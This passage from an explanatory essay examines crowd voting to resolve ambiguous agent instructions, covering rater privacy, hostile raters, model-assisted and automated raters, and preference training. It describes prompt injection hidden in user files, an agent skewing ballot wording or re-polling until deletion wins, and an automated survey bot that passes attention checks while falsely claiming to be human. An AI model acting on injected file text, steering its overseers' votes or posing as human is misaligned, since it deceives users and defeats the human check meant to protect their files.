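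A company can instead show more to fewer people whom it has vetted, as Calendar.help did with staff who had signed non-disclosure agreements. This costs more than using an open crowd and makes it harder to find nine raters at short notice. Non-disclosure agreements also have a drawback for users. At Sama, they discouraged workers from talking publicly about what they saw, even though those workers had the best evidence of any privacy problem.

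### Careless and hostile raters

Raters can misuse what they see, or simply not care. Huang and colleagues found both in Chorus, a chat assistant whose workers voted on each other's messages.

The recorded conversations, including internal tests, contained only two incidents of open hostility. In one, a user asked how to back up a database and got a link to a comedy video, followed by an insult. In the other, a worker mocked a user in academia for a supposed fear of never finding a job. The workers may have suspected that this user had posted the task himself.

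Chorus skipped the vote when only one or two workers were present, so nothing could stop such a message. Even if it had held a vote with so few workers, the sender's own support would have passed the 40% threshold. The obvious defence is to require a minimum number of voters before the agent acts. The user then waits longer at quiet times, which is usually acceptable for a folder but would be irritating in a chat.

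A second group of workers showed too much interest in users. One asked a user what their PhD was about, and another demanded a user's real name, claiming Chorus needed to "verify" it. Huang and colleagues believe that most of these workers meant well. In the crowd method, raters can't write to the user, so they can only ask her such questions if the agent passes them on. If the agent does pass on questions, it should reject any that ask who she is.

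In Chorus, spammers did the most to disrupt other workers. Some sent replies such as "yeah" or "Sure you can" regardless of what the user had asked. Others filled the board where workers kept notes about the user, and one posted the letter "a" fifty times. Workers could not vote on these notes. A few workers voted for almost every message, which weakened the voting on messages.

A ballot that gives each rater a single choice prevents that kind of spam, but not sabotage. Under the seven-out-of-nine rule, two hostile raters can't force a wrong reading through, but they can easily block the right one, because all seven of the others must then choose it. If honest raters are each right 70% of the time, two saboteurs reduce the chance of a correct consensus from 46% to 8%. The agent can lower the threshold to resist sabotage, but this makes mistaken agreement more likely. Before a deletion, it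 is safer to accept blocked votes and leave the files alone.

#### The user who thought Chorus was a machine

Raters need protection from users as well. One Chorus user sent workers sexual content, profanity, hate speech and descriptions of criminal threats for nearly three sessions. Huang and colleagues concluded from the messages that this user had taken Chorus for "a machine learning tech". When the user realised that people were answering, they apologised and then had a normal conversation.

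An agent that secretly consults people invites the same mistake. If users know that people may read their instructions, some will probably write more politely and others will leave out private details. The notice required for consent therefore protects raters too, but the omitted details might have helped them choose between interpretations.

Raters also need a quick way to report abusive users and other problems. Chorus workers asked for one, and after Huang and colleagues gave them a contact address and an identifier for each session, the researchers received more reports and found the problems faster. The price of a vote does not include the cost of having someone read those reports.

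### Whether the raters are human

A rater may have a language model answer for them. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, measured how often people do this in surveys by recording how 250 participants typed, copied and pasted. They flagged people who copied a survey question and pasted in text from elsewhere, people who pasted something for every open question, and people who admitted using a model. On the same five-minute survey in the summer of 2025, they flagged 8% of participants from Prolific and 83.7% of those from Mechanical Turk.

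These cases are only suspected, since nobody knew for certain who had used a model, but misclassification is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. However, 34.3% of one Prolific sample in 2024 reported using AI for open-ended survey questions, though that figure may cover more than one survey.

Xu and Malkin looked for model use in written answers, but a vote on a ballot takes only a click. The suspected model users did worse than other participants on a multiple-choice comprehension question (67.4% correct compared with 90.9%), although current models answered it easily. Many of these participants probably clicked at random instead of asking a model, and they might vote carelessly on a ballot too. Asking for written reasons would give the agent something to check, but it would also give raters more incentive to use a model.

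Copied answers are dangerous because they can easily produce a wrong consensus. Suppose seven of the nine raters paste the ballot into the same model, which gives them all the same answer and picks the right reading 80% of the time. Their seven votes are enough for a consensus, which is wrong 20% of the time. If nine people were each independently right 80% of the time, they would reach a wrong consensus in only about 0.03% of votes. The agent would be paying seven people for one model's answer, and that model might be the one the agent itself runs on.

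The choice of platform matters a great deal. If raters decide separately whether to use a model, the chance that at least seven of nine use one is below one in a million when the overall rate is 8%, but about 83% when the rate is 83.7%. The measured rates apply to written answers, so the rates for ballots could be quite different.

A rater can also ask a model for advice and then vote without pasting anything, so records of pasting won't detect it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* warns that answers formed this way look human but carry the model's distortions.

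#### Automated respondents

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a fully automated rater around OpenAI's o4-mini. The program gave itself an age, an education and an income, kept track of its earlier answers, and typed one key at a time with plausible errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. When asked to type 17 if it was human or the first digits of pi if it was a language model, it always typed 17.

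Westwood also showed that someone could instruct the program to shift a poll's results. In the crowd method, an attacker could use this to fill a ballot with votes for one reading, but would first have to get several such programs accepted as raters for the same question. Westwood didn't attempt this.

Commercial browser agents are more honest, at least with simple prompts. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three such agents to complete surveys. Gemini refused all 90 times. Claude completed the ordinary survey in 17 of 30 attempts, but always refused when the survey asked for answers without AI. Perplexity completed that version in 7 of 30 attempts, though it never promised to avoid AI. When asked at the end whether they had used a model, Claude and Perplexity almost always admitted it. Asking raters not to use AI, and later asking whether they did, is therefore an easy way to screen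 out some automated raters, but it can't stop a program whose owner has told it to lie.

The evidence that such programs have already entered surveys is much weaker. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint by Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues, who checked about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and flagged fewer than 1%. They also flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Most of those flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots, because they were very inconsistent, while chatbots that took the same survey did better than people.

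Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. In the researchers' own test, it correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 by people, but Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about his work, because he has withheld the code. They distinguish a program that completes one survey from one that keeps an account on a managed platform, which must also pass checks on its identity, device data and long-term behaviour. Gordon is a co-author, so this is partly a company defending its own product, but the distinction is sound. Westwood showed that a program can answer like a person, but we don't yet know whether it can remain a trusted rater for months.

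Platforms now offer more checks, but each has a drawback. Persistent identities and device records reduce raters' privacy. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of the responses were of low quality, such as a bare "yes" to an open question. A much milder measure is to ask people not to use AI. On Prolific, the share suspected of using it fell from 8% to zero with this request, though with about 50 people in each group this could be chance.

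Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk, the platform with the worst figures, on 30 September 2026 (Amazon Mechanical Turk, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*, 2026). On the same day, companies lost the option of using its workers to review AI output through Amazon's cloud services. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* reports that Amazon cited only an internal assessment, and that Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific now recruit people for similar work. Anyone building the crowd method today would have to measure speed, price and honesty again on one of these platforms.

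### Steering the ballot

Honest human raters can still be misled, because the agent writes everything they see. Suppose the agent is biased towards deleting the duplicates, perhaps only because that was its first guess. It could offer a choice between "remove nine redundant copies to free up space" and "move files into a new folder structure that colleagues may find confusing". Both describe real readings of the instruction, but the wording favours the first. There seem to be no documented cases of an agent doing this to a crowd, but it could happen without any intent to deceive, because a model biased towards one reading may well describe that reading more clearly.

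A fixed template leaves much less room for persuasion. Each entry would state the action, the number of files it affects and whether the user can undo it, and a program would supply the numbers. A second model that doesn't know the agent's preference could write the remaining words. This adds little overhead, but some readings will not fit a template.

The company can also test the wording by showing different versions to different raters. With nine people in each group, chance often produces a gap of two votes, so a test on a single instruction would detect only a very strong effect. A company that runs thousands of polls could pool the results to find out whether the reading its agent prefers wins more often when the agent writes the ballot.

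Even with neutral wording, an agent could influence the outcome by repeating the poll. If raters are evenly divided between two readings, at least seven of nine will choose deletion about 9% of the time. An agent that kept polling until that happened would succeed within ten polls 61% of the time. It should therefore get only one poll per instruction and report every vote it bought to the user. Under this limit, it would need a person's approval to repeat a poll even after a genuine technical failure.

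#### Instructions hidden in the user's files

Someone other than the agent may also steer the vote. Xu and Malkin mention that some researchers hide instructions in their surveys, for example as white text on a white background. People don't see the text, but a language model reads it and may follow it, which reveals which participants use one. Xu and Malkin did not test this method and describe its success as anecdotal.

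The same trick would work against an agent that reads files before it describes them. A document in the shared folder could contain an invisible line telling any AI system to report that the owner wants all earlier versions removed. Even a file name can carry such a message. If the agent repeated this to the raters as fact, nine honest raters would probably vote for deletion, and their agreement would make the deletion look more legitimate than if the agent had acted alone.

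The agent can defend itself by building the description from file sizes, dates and checksums, without reading any text. But this would also hide a genuine note from the user, such as the one asking to keep every version until the client signs. If the agent does pass on text from a file, it should tell raters where the text came from and who last edited the file, so that they can doubt a surprising instruction in a document that an outsider uploaded yesterday.

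### Responsibility and working conditions

No court appears to have ruled on who must pay when an agent causes damage on a crowd's advice. The raters are poor candidates because they answered a question about what somebody meant, from a description they could not check, and had no control over what the agent did next. The company that runs the agent chose the raters, the threshold and the actions that a vote could trigger, so it was best able to prevent the harm and has the strongest reason to take responsibility for it. A rater who lies is also at fault, but a sound procedure shouldn't let one dishonest rater cause a deletion.

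A user's general consent to outside review does not shift much of this responsibility to her, because she can't judge a poll that happens while she is asleep. To settle a dispute, the company needs to keep the ballot, the description and the votes. Those records contain private material, so the company must also decide how long to keep them and who may open them.

Companies may well try to blame their contractors. After the reports about its glasses, Meta ended its contract with Sama and said Sama did not meet its standards. Sama replied that nobody had told it of any failure. Sama made 1,108 workers redundant with six days' notice, and a labour organiser alleged that Meta was retaliating against those who had spoken out. Meta did not respond to that allegation. According to The Next Web, the workers had no way to flag footage that seemed to lack consent, and couldn't refuse the work without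 risking their jobs.

Judging a description of a folder is usually milder work, but user files can contain disturbing pictures, and viewing such material can cause serious harm. Of 144 content moderators from Sama's earlier work for Facebook who were clinically assessed, 81% were diagnosed with severe or extremely severe post-traumatic stress. Raters should therefore know what kind of material they may see and be able to skip a ballot without losing pay. When a rater skips, the agent needs a replacement and has to wait longer.

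Efforts to catch dishonest raters should not deprive honest ones of fair pay. Xu and Malkin paid every participant $15 an hour, including those they suspected of using a model. This rewards some dishonest people, but withholding pay because a log shows pasted text would also punish people who write their answers in another program first. The European Union's Platform Work Directive may give raters firmer rights. Member states have until December 2026 to adopt rules on employment status and management by algorithm, and The Next Web reports that platforms for small paid tasks fall within their scope.

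## Replacing live raters with stored judgements and models

A company can avoid most of the delay and privacy risk of a live poll by collecting people's judgements before any user needs them. Evorus did this on a small scale, using old votes to train a model to predict which chat messages workers would accept. For the shared folder, a company could invent a few hundred folders, ask people what a user would most probably want if they wrote "clean this up" about each one, and train its agent on the answers. The agent could then act on a real instruction at once, without showing the files to outsiders. But the stored answers might not fit this user's folder, or might no longer match how people use the words.

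### Preference ratings as votes on a reading

Assistants trained on human ratings already contain judgements of this kind. Developers show people several replies to the same prompt, ask which is best, and train the model to produce replies that people would rate highly. When the prompt is unclear, a rater has to choose an interpretation before comparing the replies. If the prompt is "clean this up" and the replies are equally good plans, one for sorting the files and another for deleting duplicates, her preference depends mostly on what she thinks the prompt means.

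Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write and rank replies for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors had to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and to skip the prompt if the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors, who saw only the prompt, may have understood it differently from the user who wrote it. A crowd's vote has the same limit.

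Skipping very unclear prompts makes sense when the aim is good training data, but it removes the cases where a crowd would be most useful. The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of their comparisons, but this figure doesn't show how often they chose the same reading, because they may also have disagreed about style or accuracy.

Training turns their preferences into a score for each reply. A second model, the reward model, learns scores such that the difference between two of them is the log odds that a rater prefers the first reply. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the sorting plan because they take "clean this up" to mean sorting. Then

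score(sort) − score(delete) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

The assistant next learns to produce high-scoring replies, while a penalty keeps it close to its earlier behaviour. In the simplest version of this method, the best compromise multiplies the earlier probability of each reply by exp(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the assistant was equally likely to sort or delete before, and β is 0.2 (an invented value), the odds in favour of sorting become

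(0.7/0.3)^(1/0.2) = (7/3)⁵ ≈ 69 to 1.

A 70% majority among raters has produced an assistant that sorts almost 99% of the time. With β equal to 1, it would have kept the 70 to 30 split, and any weaker penalty exaggerates the majority. Preference training can therefore make an assistant follow the common reading almost every time. An agent that sees nine live raters split five to four has a reason to stop, but the trained assistant may sort the files without any sign that raters were divided.

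This is less of a problem if the ratings cover many settings. The reward model scores a reply together with its prompt, so it can learn that people usually want a shared folder sorted and a folder of old downloads emptied, provided someone collects ratings for both. It also matters whose prompts the raters see. InstructGPT's contractors read prompts that real customers had typed into a test page, which carried a notice that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. Invented folders protect users' privacy better, though they are probably tidier than real ones.

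### Judging a question by what happens next

Ratings of single replies may also teach an assistant not to ask questions. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that raters who see only the next reply prefer a complete answer based on a guess to a question whose benefit comes later. They propose that raters answer the question themselves and see how the assistant uses their answer before giving a rating.

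Suppose ten people write "clean this up": six want sorting, three want deletion and one wants the document reformatted. An agent that immediately sorts the files satisfies six of them, while one that asks which they want satisfies nobody at first but may satisfy all ten once they answer. Judging the agent after its second reply therefore favours asking. Counting each person's result separately also matters, because a majority label of "sort" would leave out the other four.

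Zhang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users instead of live raters. They used short factual questions to which human annotators had given different answers. For each answer, a language model played a user who wanted that answer and replied to the assistant's question accordingly. The score for the assistant's question was the share of these simulated users who then got the answer they wanted. Ties between asking and answering directly counted in favour of the direct answer, which discouraged needless questions.

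The table gives F1 scores for how well the assistant's answers matched the wanted ones.

| What the assistant does | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Asks, after training on example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Asks, after further training on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Asks, after further training on simulated outcomes | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

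Simulated outcomes beat single-reply ratings by 4 to 6 points on every model. This is only indirect evidence about human raters, because the ratings came from a reward model trained on more than 3.8 million preferences between single replies by various language models. The result suggests that such ratings are a poor guide to which question will help. It is plausible that people prefer a confident guess to a question, but this test only ranked questions against each other.

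In another version, the assistant could choose between asking and answering. Training on outcomes made Llama 2 ask for clarification on 56% of the questions instead of 12%, and raised its F1 from 21.3 to 24.3. However, its choices matched the annotators' labels of which questions were ambiguous only 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking equally often but at random. It was better at recognising clear questions that it could answer correctly without help.

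The simulated users also replied whenever the question made sense to them. An agent trained this way might learn to rely on answers that a user on a plane can't give. To prepare the agent for absent users, the simulation would have to include users who never reply, or raters who answer for them without knowing what they meant.

### Training a model to list the readings

Even if nobody can answer a question, the agent needs a good list of readings for a ballot or a preview. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to write such lists. In one of their examples, a user asks a film database for horror films and thrillers with a 20-million budget. The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. The model writes out each reading, up to five, with its own database query.

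The training data need several valid answers to a request, but nobody has to write down the readings behind them. Such answers accumulate whenever annotators disagree, so the method makes use of disagreement that averaging would discard. The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

- for an ambiguous request, the number of valid answers found divided by the number that exist (recall)
- for a clear request, the number of valid answers found divided by the number listed (precision)

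If "clean this up" has three valid outcomes and the model lists two of them, it scores 2/3. If it lists all three and adds a fourth that nobody would want, it still scores 1. For a clear instruction, a model that lists the right action and two wrong ones scores only 1/3.

On ambiguous database requests, the trained model found every valid answer 74.1% of the time, up from 3.8% before training. A much larger model, with 235 billion parameters, did so 18.3% of the time with the same prompt. On a second database benchmark, not used in training, the trained model found every valid answer 49.1% of the time and the larger one 38.2%. The trained model had evidently learned something general about ambiguity, although it still missed at least one valid answer about half the time on unfamiliar databases.

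The model did less well on questions about short passages of text. It found every valid answer to 61.0% of the ambiguous questions, but on clear questions only 40.7% of the answers it listed were right, almost unchanged from 40.6% before training. Saparina and Lapata had made three quarters of the training examples ambiguous, and the reward for those examples doesn't penalise extra readings, which may explain why the model kept listing too many. They consider extra readings safer than silently committing to a wrong one. That is true when a user can skim the list, but in the crowd method, if the model lists three readings of a clear instruction, nine people have to vote on them unnecessarily.

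Three annotators also checked 172 pairs of readings and answers, and judged that about nine in ten readings fit their answers. This doesn't show that a user would have meant any of those readings, and the lists don't include probabilities. So a model like this could replace raters in listing readings, but not in voting on them.

### Training a model to ask

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, separate the decision to ask from the quality of the question. Their training method, CIGAsk, has a reward for each. The reward for the decision relies on annotators' labels of which requests are ambiguous:

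| | The model asks | The model answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

The reward for the question measures how much the user's reply helped. A fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and without it, and the reward is 0.3 times the logarithm of the ratio. If the reply raises the probability from 30% to 90%, the reward is 0.3 × ln 3, or about 0.33. A vague question gets almost no reward. For example, one financial table listed figures for both 2018 and 2019. The user merely repeated the request in reply to an untrained model's question asking for more context, but gave the year in reply to the trained model's question about which period was meant.

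The copy has to stay fixed, or the scores drift as the model learns. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained to score its own questions, F1 on the financial questions fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

The best version asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous financial questions and 26.0% of the clear ones. Only 16% of the questions in the dataset are ambiguous. Out of 1,000 requests with that mix, the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about six in ten of its clarifying questions would be needless. A user may tolerate that if each answer takes one click, but sending every clarifying question to nine paid raters would spend most of the money on requests that were already clear.

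The simulated user, played by GPT-4o, always knew the intended meaning and cooperated. Li and colleagues also warn that the labels reflect the annotators' own idea of what is ambiguous, so the model may work less well for groups of users who phrase things differently. A request that looks clear to the annotators may have a second meaning in a trade or region they don't know, and the model would be penalized for asking about it.

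### A panel of model raters

Another way to avoid live raters is to have language models vote instead. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used such a panel to interpret rules for AI systems in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution and asked five models whether replies in real conversations complied with each rule.

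On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. A rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit" divided the panel in more than 85% of conversations. He and colleagues measured how divided the panel was by calculating the entropy of its judgements, which is 0.72 bits for a vote of four to one and 0.97 bits for a vote of three to two.

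They then borrowed two remedies from the law. One was to tell all five models to follow the same interpretive strategy, much as a court follows accepted principles of interpretation. They tested twelve strategies, including a narrow reading close to the text and a broad one guided by the rule's purpose. On the five most disputed rules, the models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no strategy to follow. How much a strategy helped varied by rule.

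The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. A single model simulated twelve interpreters by judging each conversation once under each of the twelve strategies. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers favoured those that made the twelve judgements agree. They replaced an instruction to minimise overall threats to humanity with one to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm. Average entropy over 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.413 to 0.033.

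Rewriting a rule to increase agreement can also change its meaning. One original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and cruelty, while its replacement says they must not "promote or condone" them. A response that never mentions cruelty could break the first rule and satisfy the second. Seven people reviewed the rewritten rules, and most saw no substantial change in the chosen versions, but He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may not match what the rulemaker intended.

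The procedure would be easy to adapt to the folder. The agent could give five models the description and the list of readings, ask what the user most probably meant, and get their votes within seconds. If the company ran the models itself, the agent could also show them the file names and comments that the company has to hide from outside raters. A split vote would be a useful warning that the instruction is unclear.

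Agreement among the models would be weaker evidence than agreement among people. All five leaned towards broad interpretations when they were given no strategy, so they may all make the same mistake. The twelve simulated interpreters are not very independent either, because four of the strategies often accounted for most of the variation. Adding more models or strategies would not necessarily make the panel more like a crowd of users.

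#### Where models and people choose differently

The Reddit study compares models with people more directly. Srikanth and colleagues had twelve models answer the forum's questions in at most five sentences, then checked which readings each answer addressed. When people were divided over a question, the models' answers were also spread over many readings. This supports using a panel of models to notice unclear instructions.

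When people converged on one reading, though, the models tended either to converge on a different one or to remain spread out. This is a serious objection to replacing raters with a panel of models, because raters are there to supply the common reading. Five models could all vote for a reading that few people would choose, and the agent would mistake their agreement for a consensus among people.

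The models' answers were also much broader, addressing 77% of the listed readings on average, compared with 44% for one person's answer. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because two of those tested, GPT-4o and a version of Gemma, had written the lists. The breadth helps a reader who can pick out the relevant part, and the models usually included something about the reading people preferred. It doesn't help an agent that has to choose between sorting and deleting. Srikanth and colleagues suggest that models may give broad answers because they are trained on how satisfied people are with their answers. If so, the preference ratings that make an assistant commit to one reading when it acts may also make it cover every reading when it writes.

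These models are no longer current, so a company that wants to use a panel should measure the gap for its own models. It can do this by giving the same ballots to the panel and to people, then counting how often the winning readings differ. Without that comparison, agreement within the panel is weak evidence that it can replace a crowd.

### What live ratings are still needed for

Stored judgements are weakest in situations that nobody rated. If the storage company adds photo albums to its product, it can't tell from ratings of document folders whether "clean this up" includes deleting blurred pictures. A model trained to list readings could probably include that one, and a panel could vote on it the same day, but the company wouldn't know whether to trust the result. Live raters can draw on their own experience with photographs.

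Local conventions are harder for all of these methods. Zhang and Choi note that "She's from Boston" typically doesn't mean Boston, Georgia, but it may for somebody who lives near that town. Preference training would favour the Massachusetts city unless the prompt included the user's location and the ratings covered it. A list of readings at least includes the smaller Boston. A panel might choose correctly if the description mentioned Georgia. Live raters from all over the country would have the same trouble as the trained model. The company would need raters from the area, just as a laboratory needs colleagues who know what it means by "cleaning" data.

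Usage also changes. Zhang and Choi argue that the spread of intended meanings can't be fixed permanently, because it varies with time, place and individual preference. If the storage company introduces a "Clean up" button that deletes duplicates, many users may soon mean deletion when they type the words. An agent trained on last year's ratings will keep sorting until someone retrains it. Live raters will know about the button only if they use the product or the ballot mentions it.

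A small, regular sample of live ratings can catch such changes. Suppose 80% of raters chose sorting when the company first collected ratings. Each month, the company shows the same invented folder to 50 new raters and investigates if 33 or fewer choose sorting. If nothing has changed, this happens about 1.4% of the time. If support for sorting has dropped to 60%, the check detects the drop about 84% of the time. At the earlier price of 30 cents per one-minute vote, each monthly check costs $15 per folder. Because the folder is invented, the raters don't see anyone's real files.

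The company should use most of its live ballots where stored judgements are least reliable, such as on new features and instructions the model panel disagrees about. But it should use some on a random selection of ordinary cases. If all the models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to mark the case for review, so only a random check against people would reveal the error.
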